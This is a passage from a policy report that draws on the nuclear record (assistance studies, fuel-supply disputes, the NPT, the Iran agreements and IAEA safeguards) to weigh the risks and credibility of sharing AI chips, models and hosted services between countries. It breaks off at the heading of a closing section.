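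Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He argues that civil nuclear help trains people and builds facilities, which makes a weapons programme look cheaper and more likely to succeed, so a government that later feels threatened is more tempted to start one. He found the link between civil help and weapons programmes strongest among states facing security threats, and he uses India and South Africa as examples.

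Fuhrmann's most disputed finding is that even ordinary help, such as training scientists or supplying a research or power reactor, made weapons more likely. He concluded that no form of nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof" and advised the United States and other large suppliers to reconsider their willingness to help. If he is right, supplying reactors but refusing enrichment plants still leaves a good deal of risk.

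Fuhrmann developed the argument in his 2012 book *Atomic Assistance*. According to a summary by the Rising Powers Initiative, an academic research programme, he argues that suppliers use nuclear help to strengthen allies, limit adversaries and secure oil, and that they underestimate the danger. His cases include American help to Iran from 1957 to 1979, Soviet help to Libya from 1975 to 1986, and French, Italian and Brazilian exports to Iraq from 1975 to 1981. All three recipients already had weapons programmes or later started them, but none has built a bomb, so these cases are better evidence that assistance tempts states to seek weapons than that it helps them succeed.

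Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow asked whether the IAEA contributes to the spread of nuclear weapons. The agency's technical cooperation programme is the most widely available source of nuclear help, but earlier studies of assistance had left it out. Brown and Kaplow found that states receiving its aid on the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to seek weapons. This suggests that the agency's two duties conflict most where its aid comes closest to producing nuclear material. It gives no reason to cut the agency's work on cancer treatment or crops.

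### Enrichment plants and bomb designs

Matthew Kroenig studied the period from 1945 to 2000, when nine states acquired nuclear weapons. Three of them, Israel, China and Pakistan, had received sensitive nuclear assistance. After controlling for other causes, he found that states with such assistance were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons, and so were states above a certain level of industrial development.

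His explanation is largely practical. Designs for enrichment plants and implosion bombs are secret, so a state without help has to invent its own. Even with a design, engineers need skills they can learn only by working with the machines. Inexperienced teams often lose control of centrifuges, whose walls move at about 300 metres per second, and the machines crash. Between 1981 and 1991 Iraq tried and abandoned several enrichment methods before settling on one, and spent billions of dollars without getting a weapon. A supplier can provide a design that works and send technicians to run the plant, as China did for Pakistan in the early 1980s. Such help also saves money and can produce results before other governments have time to object.

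France's help to Israel is the clearest example. In 1958 Israel had an atomic energy commission and a small research reactor. France then built it a large plutonium-producing reactor and a reprocessing plant at Dimona, gave it a bomb design, trained its scientists and let Israeli observers attend French nuclear tests. Israel had assembled its first weapon by 1967.

Kroenig contrasts Israel with Egypt, which asked the Soviet Union and then China for similar help, was refused by both and never got a bomb. This is some evidence that help matters, but Egypt also had a weaker industrial base, and governments can give up for many reasons. Help did not guarantee success either, since Libya, one of A. Q. Khan's customers, later surrendered its programme. Six of Kroenig's nine nuclear states, including India and South Africa, built weapons without sensitive assistance as he defines it.

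### Power reactors

Nicholas Miller compared countries with and without nuclear energy programmes. His main data run from 1954, when the Soviet Union connected the first power reactor to a grid, to 2000. Each observation is one country in one year, and the outcome is whether that country began to pursue nuclear weapons the following year. Pursuit means a serious step, such as a cabinet-level decision or work on technology useful only for weapons.

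Countries with an operating power reactor began a weapons programme in 0.17 percent of years, compared with 0.25 percent for countries without one. When Miller also counted reactors under construction, the comparison reversed, to 0.51 percent for countries with a reactor and 0.20 percent for the rest. This second difference rests on about four new weapons programmes in one group and eleven in the other, and it fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

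Countries that build power reactors are also richer and more industrialised, which would make a bomb easier to build even without the reactors. Once Miller allowed for wealth and industry, a country with a reactor running or under construction had odds of starting a weapons programme about 1.4 times those of other countries, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by more than seven. In seven of Miller's nine main versions of the test, energy programmes were associated with slightly lower odds.

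Miller then asked whether an energy programme helped states that wanted a bomb. Of 17 weapons programmes since 1954, nine were in states that also had an energy programme, and four of those nine succeeded: France, India, Pakistan and South Africa. Three of the other eight succeeded: China, Israel and North Korea. North Korea is hard to classify because a foreign consortium briefly worked on a power reactor there before the country's first nuclear test. If North Korea is counted as having an energy programme, the success rate is 50 percent with an energy programme and about 29 percent without.

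These numbers are too small to rule out a moderate effect, as Miller accepts for his tests of weapons pursuit. They are better evidence against the stronger claim that nuclear power regularly leads to nuclear weapons. Twenty-eight countries had a power reactor running or under construction before 2010 and never pursued the bomb. Of the countries that did pursue it, only Argentina already had a working power reactor when it began, and historians dispute whether Argentina ever intended to build a weapon.

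### How an energy programme can restrain a government

Miller accepts that reactors and trained staff make a bomb technically easier to build. He thinks two political effects roughly cancel this out.

Other governments watch energy programmes closely, because reactors are visible, foreign companies visit them, and they usually come with inspectors. Miller checked this against 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of 15 countries that were pursuing weapons. Analysts underestimated the weapons programme in about 15 percent of assessments where the country had an energy programme, and in about 52 percent where it did not. But they were not much more accurate overall about countries with energy programmes, because they mostly overestimated those countries' weapons programmes instead. The US government may also have kept its most embarrassing errors secret, which would distort the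 sample.

A country with reactors also has more to lose by seeking weapons. A few countries supply most of the world's reactor fuel and equipment, and they can stop deliveries. Countries pursuing weapons faced American sanctions in 29 percent of years if they had a nuclear energy programme, compared with about 9 percent if they did not.

Peaceful nuclear assistance can make a country dependent on its supplier, as happened in Sweden. The Swedish government set up a civil programme in the late 1940s partly to make plutonium for weapons. By the early 1960s the programme was using American heavy water under a cooperation agreement, and Swedish officials found that it would be cheaper to run reactors on enriched uranium from the United States. That would have brought American inspections, so the weapons option became harder to keep. In Taiwan, which had a weapons programme, officials met in 1977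 to discuss American demands. Most favoured accepting them because nuclear power would soon provide half the island's electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Miller warns that these are favourable examples, since both governments were friendly to the United States and had other reasons to give way.

The restraints also failed in important cases. The United States did not threaten France with sanctions. South Africa expected sanctions to continue because of apartheid, whatever it did about its bomb. The United States imposed nuclear sanctions on India and Pakistan in the late 1970s but waived them when other foreign policy goals seemed more urgent. Miller concludes that the link between energy and weapons stays weak only if suppliers are ready to impose serious penalties.

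Civil help may even slow a weapons programme directly. Hymans (2011), writing about Yugoslavia, argues that international cooperation may often hamper the growth of developing countries' ability to make weapons. Yugoslavia considered building a bomb but never did. One country cannot establish a general rule, but the case is a reason not to assume that every reactor or training course brings the recipient closer to a weapon.

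### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement between Fuhrmann and Miller comes from what they count. Fuhrmann counts agreements, including those on research reactors, training and materials, while Miller counts only power reactors whose construction has begun. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never started building a power reactor. When Fuhrmann tested power agreements separately, he still found a link with weapons pursuit, but an agreement may reflect a government's interest in nuclear technology more than any help it received.

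Miller's narrower measure also has a weakness, because it leaves out research reactors. India appears in his data as a country with an energy programme because it was building power reactors, but the plutonium for its 1974 explosion came from Cirus, a research reactor. His results are therefore a good guide to the effects of selling a power station but a poor guide to the effects of selling a large research reactor without inspections.

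Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for civil nuclear help. Miller tries to reduce this problem by measuring weapons programmes a year after reactors, but governments can plan much further ahead than that, as Sweden's did. In five of his cases (France, North Korea, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan), the government began building power reactors only after it had started its weapons programme.

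Suppliers choose their customers as well. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann 2009) found that strategic interests explain civil nuclear deals much better than concern about proliferation does. Kroenig found similar motives behind sensitive assistance, which states tend to give to countries that share an enemy with them. The Soviet Union helped China partly because it feared an American attack on the Chinese mainland. A country with a dangerous enemy is therefore more likely both to receive help and to want a bomb, so help and weapons programs could go together even if the help has no effect. Statisticians can control for alliances and past conflicts, but not for every threat a government perceives.

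The opposite bias is possible too. If suppliers refuse reactors to the countries they trust least, energy programmes will look safer than they are. Miller found few such refusals. The clearest case of a successful refusal was Libya, which had already started a weapons programme.

Researchers also disagree about which governments were pursuing weapons. The data Miller uses list Australia and Egypt as pursuing them in 1966, when American intelligence concluded that neither was. There are so few cases that how a researcher treats one country can change the results. Iran's first power reactor was suspended when its weapons programme began, and if Miller excludes Iran, the early sign of a link between reactors and weapons largely disappears. Kroenig studies acquisition, which is easier to observe reliably than pursuit but even rarer, so he has fewer cases.

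Researchers have not settled on an estimate of assistance's effect. In *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2010), Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues replied to Fuhrmann's article. By 2016 researchers had proposed more than 30 supposedly significant predictors of nuclear proliferation. Mark Bell, a political scientist, tested them together that year and found that most did little to explain or predict which states sought the bomb. Any single positive result about assistance therefore deserves some suspicion.

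### Reactors compared with enrichment and reprocessing

The evidence is strongest against sharing enrichment and reprocessing technology. Both Kroenig's statistics and the histories of individual countries support this. South Africa, India and Pakistan all used civil energy programmes to justify plants that later made material for weapons.

The evidence suggests that power reactors with imported fuel and inspections have little or no effect on whether states build weapons. But this finding comes from a period when suppliers often withheld the more dangerous plants. In the 1970s the United States stopped or restricted planned sales of enrichment or reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. If those sales had gone ahead freely, energy programmes might have a worse proliferation record. Miller's results therefore support selling reactors under controls, but give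 little support to selling the whole fuel cycle.

Training engineers and supplying research reactors fall in between. Fuhrmann found that both add to the risk, and India is an example, but his measure cannot easily separate the effect of the help from the aims of the governments that sought it. A research reactor is much less dangerous if it is inspected and the country has no reprocessing plant. Inspection cannot undo an engineer's training, but the engineer still needs fissile material to build a weapon.

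Even enrichment and reprocessing facilities do not make a bomb inevitable. Twenty-one countries, including Japan, Germany and the Netherlands, have developed them without acquiring nuclear weapons. These countries have nuclear latency, the ability to build a weapon fairly quickly if they decide to. Miller considers this outcome imperfect but much better than the countries having nuclear weapons.

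He also opposes making every buyer publicly renounce enrichment and reprocessing, as the Emirates did. He argues that buyers can go to Russia instead, which would lose the United States its influence over them, and that the United States could discourage enrichment through quieter diplomacy and the threat of sanctions. This is a reasonable argument for dropping the public promise, but it does not justify supplying an enrichment plant, which the 2026 Saudi agreement leaves open as a possibility.

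### Which kinds of AI sharing carry similar risks

In the AI governance literature, Trager reports the critics' claim that sharing peaceful technology led some states to develop weapons they would not otherwise have built. Belfield comes closest to applying the distinction between fuel and enrichment to AI when he compares a central AI project to an enrichment plant that supplies fuel to national power stations. The table below extends his comparison by inference from the nuclear record, because nobody has measured how sharing AI affects the spread of dangerous AI.

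| What a country receives | Closest nuclear counterpart | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access to a model that refuses dangerous requests | Imported reactor fuel | The country gets a useful product, and the supplier can monitor use and stop supply |
| Courses for engineers and officials | Training of nuclear scientists | The skills stay, and can serve either purpose |
| A large cluster of chips with no limits on training | An enrichment plant | The same machines can make an ordinary model or a dangerous one |
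| Chipmaking machines and advanced training methods | Centrifuge designs and manufacturing knowledge | The country can go on without the supplier |
| Weights of a model with dangerous abilities | Material ready for a weapon | The hardest work is finished, and the supplier cannot recover the copies |

The nuclear evidence seems likely to apply to AI in two ways. Sensitive assistance was dangerous because it let a state skip the hardest steps, and the weights of a highly capable model would do the same for anyone who could not train one. Power reactors were safer where the buyer's activities stayed visible and the buyer still depended on the supplier. Hosted access to a model keeps users visible and dependent in the same way, but letting them download the model does not.

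The comparison is weakest for hosted models. Fuel enriched to 5 percent cannot explode, but a model that usually refuses to help with a weapon may still help if the request is cleverly worded. Its safety depends on the provider's safeguards, and a provider that removed them would be supplying something much closer to the weapon. Nuclear studies also measure decisions by governments, which can be warned through diplomats and risk losing their reactors. A terrorist group with a hosted account has no electricity supply that others could threaten, so the restraint that Miller describes would hardly affect it.

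The nuclear findings give little reason to refuse other countries training in AI. AI skills are useful in almost every industry, people can learn most of them from published work, and an engineer without chips or model weights can do little at the frontier. A supplier worried about the most dangerous uses would gain more by limiting instruction in a few areas, such as how to train the largest models or remove their safeguards, than by closing its courses to foreigners.

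## Are promised benefits delivered, and do they secure restraint?

Nuclear help that carries some risk may still be worth giving if it persuades governments to forgo nuclear weapons. This works only if suppliers deliver what they promise and recipients value it more than the option of building a bomb.

### The IAEA's technical cooperation programme

The IAEA gives most of its help through a technical cooperation programme, which provides equipment, training and expert advice. IAEA director general Rafael Grossi told the Board of Governors in June 2025 that the programme had supported 151 countries and territories the year before, including 36 of the least developed countries. The programme's main areas were health and nutrition, followed by food and agriculture, and then teaching and preserving nuclear knowledge. Typical projects equip cancer clinics, rear sterile insects to control pests,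 or use isotopes to trace groundwater.

Members pay for this mainly through a voluntary fund, which had a target of €96 million in 2024. IAEA records show that 111 of the 177 member states paid their full share that year, 16 paid part and 50 paid nothing. The fund still reached 95 percent of its target. By the end of 2025 payments had risen to 99.6 percent, according to the G-77 and China (2026), a group of developing countries, but the programme's total new resources had fallen.

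Safeguards have firmer funding because they are paid for from the regular budget, and every member must contribute to it. The IAEA put that budget at €435.8 million for operations in 2025, and safeguards take more than a third of it, around €160 million. The comparison somewhat understates funding for promotional work, since the regular budget also pays for the agency's laboratories and the staff who manage projects.

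Recipients of technical cooperation have long asked for funding that is "sufficient, assured and predictable". In June 2026 the G-77 and China also objected to any conditions on this cooperation and complained that some governments block equipment or refuse visas to experts from developing countries. On the donor side, the Australian Mission to the UN in Vienna stresses in *Strengthening of the Agency's technical cooperation activities* (2026) that resources should go mainly to the countries with the greatest development needs.

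If €96 million were divided evenly, each recipient would get about €640,000 a year, while a single power reactor costs billions. The agency delivers roughly what its members agree to fund, which can help a hospital but is almost irrelevant to a national electricity supply. Governments and companies supply reactors and fuel, and they have been less reliable in delivering them.

### Fuel for Tarapur

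General Electric built India's Tarapur power station in the 1960s. Under a 1963 agreement, the United States promised to supply all the enriched uranium the station needed for 30 years, and India promised to use no other. In 1978, after India's nuclear explosion, Congress passed a law that required full inspection under existing contracts as well as new ones.

In 1980 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to license two shipments of nuclear fuel to India. President Carter overruled it, and the Senate upheld his decision by 48 votes to 46. Two years later President Reagan and Indira Gandhi settled the dispute by having France supply the fuel instead. France stopped when the original agreement expired in 1993, and China and later Russia supplied the fuel after that.

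American officials could argue that India had caused the problem by testing a nuclear device. Indian officials answered that Tarapur itself was under inspection and that the United States had changed the terms of a signed contract. Both sides were right, and the station kept running. But the wider restrictions on uranium sales to India left several of its other reactors short of fuel, and around 2008 they ran far below capacity.

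When India negotiated a new agreement with the United States in 2007, it insisted on protection against another fuel cutoff. The United States agreed to help India build up a reserve of fuel for the lifetime of its inspected reactors. If deliveries stopped, the two governments would call together other suppliers, such as Russia, France and Britain, to restore them.

### The closed order book of 1974

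In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission enriched nearly all the uranium that reactors outside the Soviet bloc used. It stopped accepting new orders in mid-1974 because it had committed the full capacity of its plants. It also made some existing contracts conditional, including those for reactors planned in Brazil.

The decision was commercial, and no customer had broken a promise, but it had political effects. In 1975 Brazil agreed to buy up to eight reactors from West Germany, along with enrichment and reprocessing technology. The decision also gave European governments another reason to finance Eurodif and Urenco, and the United States lost its near-monopoly. The expected shortage never came, because utilities cancelled many planned reactors.

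Brazil's military government had other reasons for wanting enrichment, including prestige and a possible weapons option, so the closed order book was partly a convenient argument. But it was convincing, and American diplomats who asked Brazil to rely on imported fuel had no good answer to it.

### Iran's stake in Eurodif

The dispute over Iran's 10 percent interest in Eurodif's French enrichment plant began with Iran's own decisions. After the 1979 revolution, the new government abandoned most of the Shah's nuclear plans, stopped its payments to Eurodif and asked France to repay Iran's billion-dollar loan. France repaid part of it in 1986 and 1987, while it was trying to free French hostages in Lebanon. The two governments reached a final settlement in 1991. Iran kept its shares but received no enriched uranium, because France held that the supply contract had lapsed.

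France could argue that Iran had broken the contract first and had no working reactor for the fuel. Iranian officials cite the case to defend enrichment at home, saying that Iran helped pay for a plant that never supplied it.

Most buyers responded to these disputes by signing contracts with several suppliers and keeping larger stocks. Fewer than half the countries with power reactors enrich uranium today. The governments that went furthest towards independence, including India, Brazil and Iran, also had military or political reasons to want it. Unreliable supply gave them a respectable argument for it and probably some extra support at home.

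### Why states accepted the NPT

Stafford and Trager argue that help with peaceful technology secured restraint. Some governments objected to the first drafts of the NPT and won the promise of peaceful technology. American intelligence had judged in 1958 that several of them could build a bomb within ten years.

This is good evidence that the promise helped get the treaty adopted, but weaker evidence about why any particular government gave up the bomb. Stafford and Trager note that states also received security guarantees. They name Egypt and Ukraine as countries that civilian nuclear help appears to have influenced, but do not examine either decision.

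Egypt signed the treaty in 1968 but ratified it only in 1981. Ratification cleared the way for President Anwar Sadat to buy power reactors from the United States and France, which he wanted to do, so peaceful technology helps explain the timing. But Egypt's weapons effort had withered after its defeat by Israel in 1967, and by 1981 it had made peace with Israel and depended on American aid. The political scientist Maria Rost Rublee also gives weight to the growing international norm against nuclear weapons. Egypt stayed in the treaty even though construction of its first power reactor, by Russia, began only in 2022.

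Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic warheads on its territory after the Soviet Union collapsed, although Moscow controlled their launch. In January 1994 Ukraine agreed with Russia and the United States to send the warheads to Russia for dismantling. In return, Russia would supply fuel for Ukraine's power reactors, which provided about a third of the country's electricity. In the first ten months, Russia was to supply 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium and Ukraine was to ship at least 200 warheads.

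In her history of the decision, *Inheriting the Bomb*, Mariana Budjeryn puts more emphasis on Ukraine's wish to be recognised as a legitimate independent state and on pressure from Washington and Moscow. Ukraine also wanted protection. Russia delivered the fuel but later broke the promise it made in the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994 to respect Ukraine's borders. The agreement shows that a government will trade weapons for peaceful benefits as part of a larger settlement, and that the promise of peaceful benefits can be the easiest to keep.

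For American allies, protection and pressure usually mattered more than technology. West Germany worried that the treaty would handicap its nuclear industry, and it pressed hard for the right to peaceful use. Yet the political scientist Gene Gerzhoy attributes its restraint mainly to an American threat to withdraw military protection if it sought its own bomb. South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975, when the United States was pressing it to abandon its weapons plans and Canada was refusing to complete a reactor sale until it ratified.

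Most of the treaty's parties had no serious interest in nuclear weapons and no means of making them. They gave up little by joining, so even a small benefit could be enough to persuade them. Their membership therefore provides almost no evidence of what would restrain a government that wanted a bomb.

Peaceful help seems to have had more influence once suppliers made it conditional. After India's nuclear explosion, most major suppliers required recipients to belong to a non-proliferation agreement. Stafford and Trager cite the political scientist Rebecca Davis Gibbons, who found in 2020 that the prospect of nuclear technology had persuaded some states to join.

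North Korea shows how little such a condition can achieve alone. It joined the NPT in 1985 because the Soviet Union required membership before selling it power reactors, but the Soviet Union never built them. In 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production in exchange for two power reactors and regular deliveries of fuel oil. IAEA inspectors confirmed the freeze for eight years. But the oil often came late, workers poured the first concrete for the reactors only in 2002, and North Korea had begun a secret enrichment programme. When the agreement collapsed in 2002, each side could point to the other's failure to keep it.

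### What Iran and its partners exchanged in 2015

The 2015 Iran nuclear agreement is easier to judge than the NPT, because its authors wrote down what each side would do and for how long. Iran negotiated it with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Its main limits were these:

| Subject | What Iran accepted | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 5,060 of its oldest type, all at Natanz | 10 years |
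| Enrichment level | No more than 3.67% uranium-235 | 15 years |
| Stock of enriched uranium | No more than 300 kg, as uranium hexafluoride | 15 years |
| Fordow, an underground plant | No enrichment | 15 years |
| Reprocessing | None | 15 years |
| Centrifuge manufacture | Continuous monitoring of key parts | 20 years |
| Uranium ore concentrate | Monitoring of all supplies | 25 years |

Iran also removed the core of a reactor at Arak that could have made weapons plutonium, and provisionally applied the Additional Protocol. American officials estimated that the limits would lengthen the time Iran needed to produce enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year.

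In return, the UN Security Council ended its sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme, the European Union lifted its oil and banking sanctions, and the United States suspended most of its penalties on foreign companies that traded with Iran. Iran regained access to tens of billions of dollars frozen abroad. The agreement also allowed limited uranium enrichment in Iran, which Iranian governments had demanded for a decade.

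Sanctions relief took effect in January 2016, and Iran's oil exports roughly doubled. Other benefits came slowly because many large banks still feared American penalties and avoided doing business with Iran. Iran ordered 100 aircraft from Airbus and received three before the United States withdrew from the nuclear deal.

Iran kept its main commitments during this time. The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was within the limits on enrichment, although its stock of heavy water twice slightly exceeded the agreed amount. In April 2018 Israel published documents from an Iranian archive about weapons work before 2004. The documents showed that Iran had lied about this work, but not that it was breaking the agreement.

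President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018. Wasil and colleagues report that his administration objected that the limits were too weak and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles and its role in regional conflicts. Critics also feared that Iran might evade the inspectors. Iran stayed within the limits for about another year while European governments tried to preserve some trade with it. The payments company they set up for this completed only one transaction, for medical goods.

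The exchange worked while both sides carried it out, and it is the best evidence in the nuclear record that benefits can secure measurable restraint. But enforcement was unequal. Any other party could restore UN sanctions if Iran cheated, and no veto could stop it, while Iran's only remedy if the United States left was to start enriching again. Stafford and Trager argue that a weaker side's ability to resume a race deters the stronger side from breaking the agreement. Iran had kept that ability, and the United States left anyway, apparently because its leaders thought sanctions and the threat of force would get them better terms.

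### Iran's programme from 2019 to December 2026

Iran passed the limits on its uranium stock and enrichment level in July 2019. It enriched uranium to 20 percent in January 2021, stopped applying the Additional Protocol the next month, and reached 60 percent in April. By June 2025 the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. With further enrichment, that would be enough for about ten weapons by the agency's usual measure.

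On 12 June 2025 Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. The IAEA planned to inspect it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities that day, and the United States later joined in. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants.

Britain, France and Germany then used the agreement's enforcement clause, and UN sanctions returned in September 2025. Iran, Russia and China disputed that this was legal. Inspectors had gone back to many of the undamaged facilities by November, according to IAEA (2025), but Iran kept them out of the bombed ones.

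The United States and Israel began a wider war against Iran on 28 February 2026. The two sides reached a ceasefire in April and a memorandum of understanding in June. American officials who read out the draft said Iran would have to at least dilute its enriched uranium, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). In exchange, the United States would waive sanctions without ending them permanently. This promise to Iran was weaker than the one made in 2015, because a president could cancel a waiver at any time. The memorandum later collapsed, partly over shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, according to Yeni Şafak's *Iran and US exchange messages via Qatar and Pakistan, envoy says*.

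By November 2026 inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites. Reuters reported that the agency did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. At a Board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

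In early December, Iran and the United States were exchanging messages only through Qatar and Pakistan. Iran was offering to reopen the strait within 48 hours if the United States lifted its naval blockade and its sanctions. According to The National's *US decision to attack Iran a 'clear miscalculation', says Guterres* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres suggested that Iran keep some enrichment in exchange for free navigation, though he expected the deadlock to last. President Trump said the United States was no longer seeking a deal, according to Albeu's *Guterres calls US attack on Iran a mistake*.

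Defenders of the withdrawal can say that bombing did more damage to Iran's plants than the agreement required. But in early 2018 inspectors could account for Iran's enriched uranium and monitor its production of centrifuge parts. In December 2026 nobody outside Iran can verify what remains of a stock that is far larger and much closer to weapon grade than in 2018.

### Withdrawals of chips and hosted services

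A government that depends on hosted AI has less time to react to a cut-off than one that depends on foreign fuel or chips, because a fuelled reactor and delivered chips keep working while the buyer looks for another supplier.

The best-known chip case is Nvidia's H20, which the company designed to comply with American controls on sales to China. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell the chip there, and the company wrote off $4.5 billion. In July the government said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15 percent of the revenue from those sales. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip. They questioned Nvidia about possible tracking or shutdown features, which some American lawmakers wanted to require. China responded to uncertain supply much as Brazil had in 1975, by putting more effort into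 alternatives.

US partners have had milder surprises. The diffusion rule's terms lasted only four months, and the licence requirements of November 2026 covered even some members of Pax Silica.

Providers of hosted services cut off several customers in 2025:

- In May the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court itself. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a European product.
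- In July Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within about a week.
- In September Anthropic barred companies from using its models if Chinese owners held more than half their shares, wherever the companies were based.
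- Later that month Microsoft disabled cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after *The Guardian* reported that the unit had used its cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls.

The first two cases involved email and office software rather than AI models, but a hosted model would be just as easy to switch off. The Israeli case is the only one of the four in which the provider acted because of what the customer had done with the service. The other customers lost access because of sanctions or ownership. A government has little reason to keep a safety promise made in exchange for access if it could lose that access anyway.

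### Making a promise of AI access credible

Nuclear buyers found several partial remedies that could carry over to AI. The simplest is a reserve. India got American support for a stock of fuel, and the IAEA keeps its own in Kazakhstan. A country that relies on a hosted model could keep an open-weight model ready, with enough chips to run it. This backup would be less capable than the best hosted systems, but it could keep a hospital or tax office working while the government found another provider.

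For a closed model, the supplier could deposit a copy of the weights with a third party, which would release it to the customer if the supplier cut off access without an agreed reason. This would suit only models that are safe to hand over, since the supplier could not get the weights back.

A contract could also limit the grounds for withdrawal and require long notice, with an exception for serious misuse. Nayara had neither protection and had to go to court after it lost the service. But as Tarapur shows, a contract can't stop a legislature from changing the law under which a company operates. A promise from the supplier's government would be more reliable than one from the company, and a treaty would be more reliable than an executive policy that the next president can reverse.

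Delivering benefits in small steps reduces what either side can lose. Ukraine shipped warheads while Russia shipped fuel, and each could stop if the other did. An AI supplier could similarly release chips in batches as inspectors confirmed that the recipient was keeping to agreed limits on training. Iran's experience suggests that the supplier should also face a penalty if it stops deliveries without an agreed reason. It might forfeit a deposit, or the recipient might be free to suspend some of its own commitments.

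Mutual dependence can partly deter a supplier from cutting off access, even without a formal penalty. The Emirates' promised investment in American data centres gives American companies a reason to argue against a sudden cut-off. Few countries can afford that kind of protection. A poorer country would have to rely on a second supplier, perhaps a Chinese one, and American officials would probably treat that as a reason to offer the country less.

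## Can peaceful and dangerous uses of AI be told apart and checked?

A supplier can release chips in batches only if inspectors can tell whether the buyer is keeping its promises. Nuclear inspectors have worked on this problem since the late 1950s without ever having a clear line between peaceful and military work.

### How close reactor fuel is to bomb material

Engineers measure the effort of enriching uranium in separative work units. They calculate it with a value function, V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x)), where x is the fraction of uranium-235. V is zero for an even mixture of uranium-235 and uranium-238 and grows as the uranium approaches either pure isotope. To find the work done on a batch, they multiply the mass in kilograms of the product, the waste and the original natural uranium by the V of each, then add the results for the product and waste and subtract the result for the natural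 uranium.

Suppose a plant takes in natural uranium containing 0.711 percent uranium-235, discharges waste at 0.3 percent, and never mixes streams of different enrichment. Producing one kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 percent then takes about 218.2 kilograms of natural uranium and leaves 217.2 kilograms of waste. The enrichment work is 1 × 1.758 + 217.2 × 5.771 − 218.2 × 4.869, or about 193 units. One kilogram of reactor fuel enriched to 4.5 percent takes 10.2 kilograms of natural uranium and about 6.2 units of work.

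That is a small fraction per kilogram, but a bomb-maker who starts from reactor fuel needs more than 20 kilograms of it for each kilogram of weapon-grade uranium. If the second step leaves waste at the natural level, which can go back into the plant as feed, the bomb-maker needs 23.6 kilograms. That much fuel takes 147 units of work to make, or 76 percent of the total. The share falls to 69 percent if the second step takes the waste down to 0.3 percent, so "about three quarters" is a fair summary.

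| Starting material | Kilograms needed for 1 kg at 90% | Share of the work already done |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5% uranium-235 | 21.4–23.6 | 69–76% |
| 20% | 4.6 | 90–92% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 98% |

The early stages of uranium enrichment take most of the effort because they remove most of the uranium-238. A large power reactor uses roughly 20 tonnes of fuel a year, which takes about 125,000 separative work units to enrich. Starting from natural uranium, an enrichment plant with that annual capacity could instead make enough weapon-grade uranium each year for about 25 bombs, at 25 kilograms per bomb. The same machinery can serve either purpose, which is one reason governments still argue over whether the right to peaceful use covers enrichment.

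### How safeguards cope

Inspectors measure a government's nuclear material so that they don't have to judge its motives. Each plant keeps accounts of its uranium and plutonium. The opening stock plus deliveries, minus shipments, should equal the closing stock, and inspectors look into any difference, called material unaccounted for. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how inspectors check the accounts. They count and weigh items, use radiation detectors and send samples to laboratories. Seals and cameras show whether anyone has touched stored material between visits. Inspectors also compare the building with its declared floor plan, so an operator cannot easily add a hidden room or pipe.

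The IAEA uses the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone could make a first bomb, to decide how much missing material matters. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Iran's 440 kilograms of 60 percent uranium contained about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, which is why it was estimated to be enough for about ten weapons. The agency aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity within about a month for material nearly ready for a weapon, and within a year for natural or low-enriched uranium.

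Accounting works less well in very large plants. Japan's reprocessing plant at Rokkasho is designed to separate about eight tonnes of plutonium a year. An error of 1 percent in measuring that flow would amount to 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors there have to rely heavily on cameras, seals and continuous monitoring, because the accounts alone could not rule out a theft.

The worst failure of nuclear inspections involved work that Iraq had not declared. Iraq belonged to the NPT, and inspectors regularly visited its declared reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They checked what Iraq showed them, as their agreement provided. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the power to search the whole country, and they found a large secret enrichment programme. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in undeclared buildings.

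In 1997 the IAEA's Board approved a model Additional Protocol. A state that adopts it must also declare its uranium mines, its manufacture of centrifuge parts and its fuel-cycle research, even where no nuclear material is present. Inspectors can visit undeclared places to resolve questions, and they can wipe surfaces to collect particles that can reveal past enrichment. They still depend on national intelligence agencies for many leads.

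Baker found no known major failure under the stronger protocol, whereas the older system repeatedly missed secret facilities. This is encouraging, but few governments are known to have tried to cheat under the protocol, and the record excludes any violations that remain secret. Inspectors also need access, which Iran has denied them at its bombed sites.

### The case against the nuclear comparison

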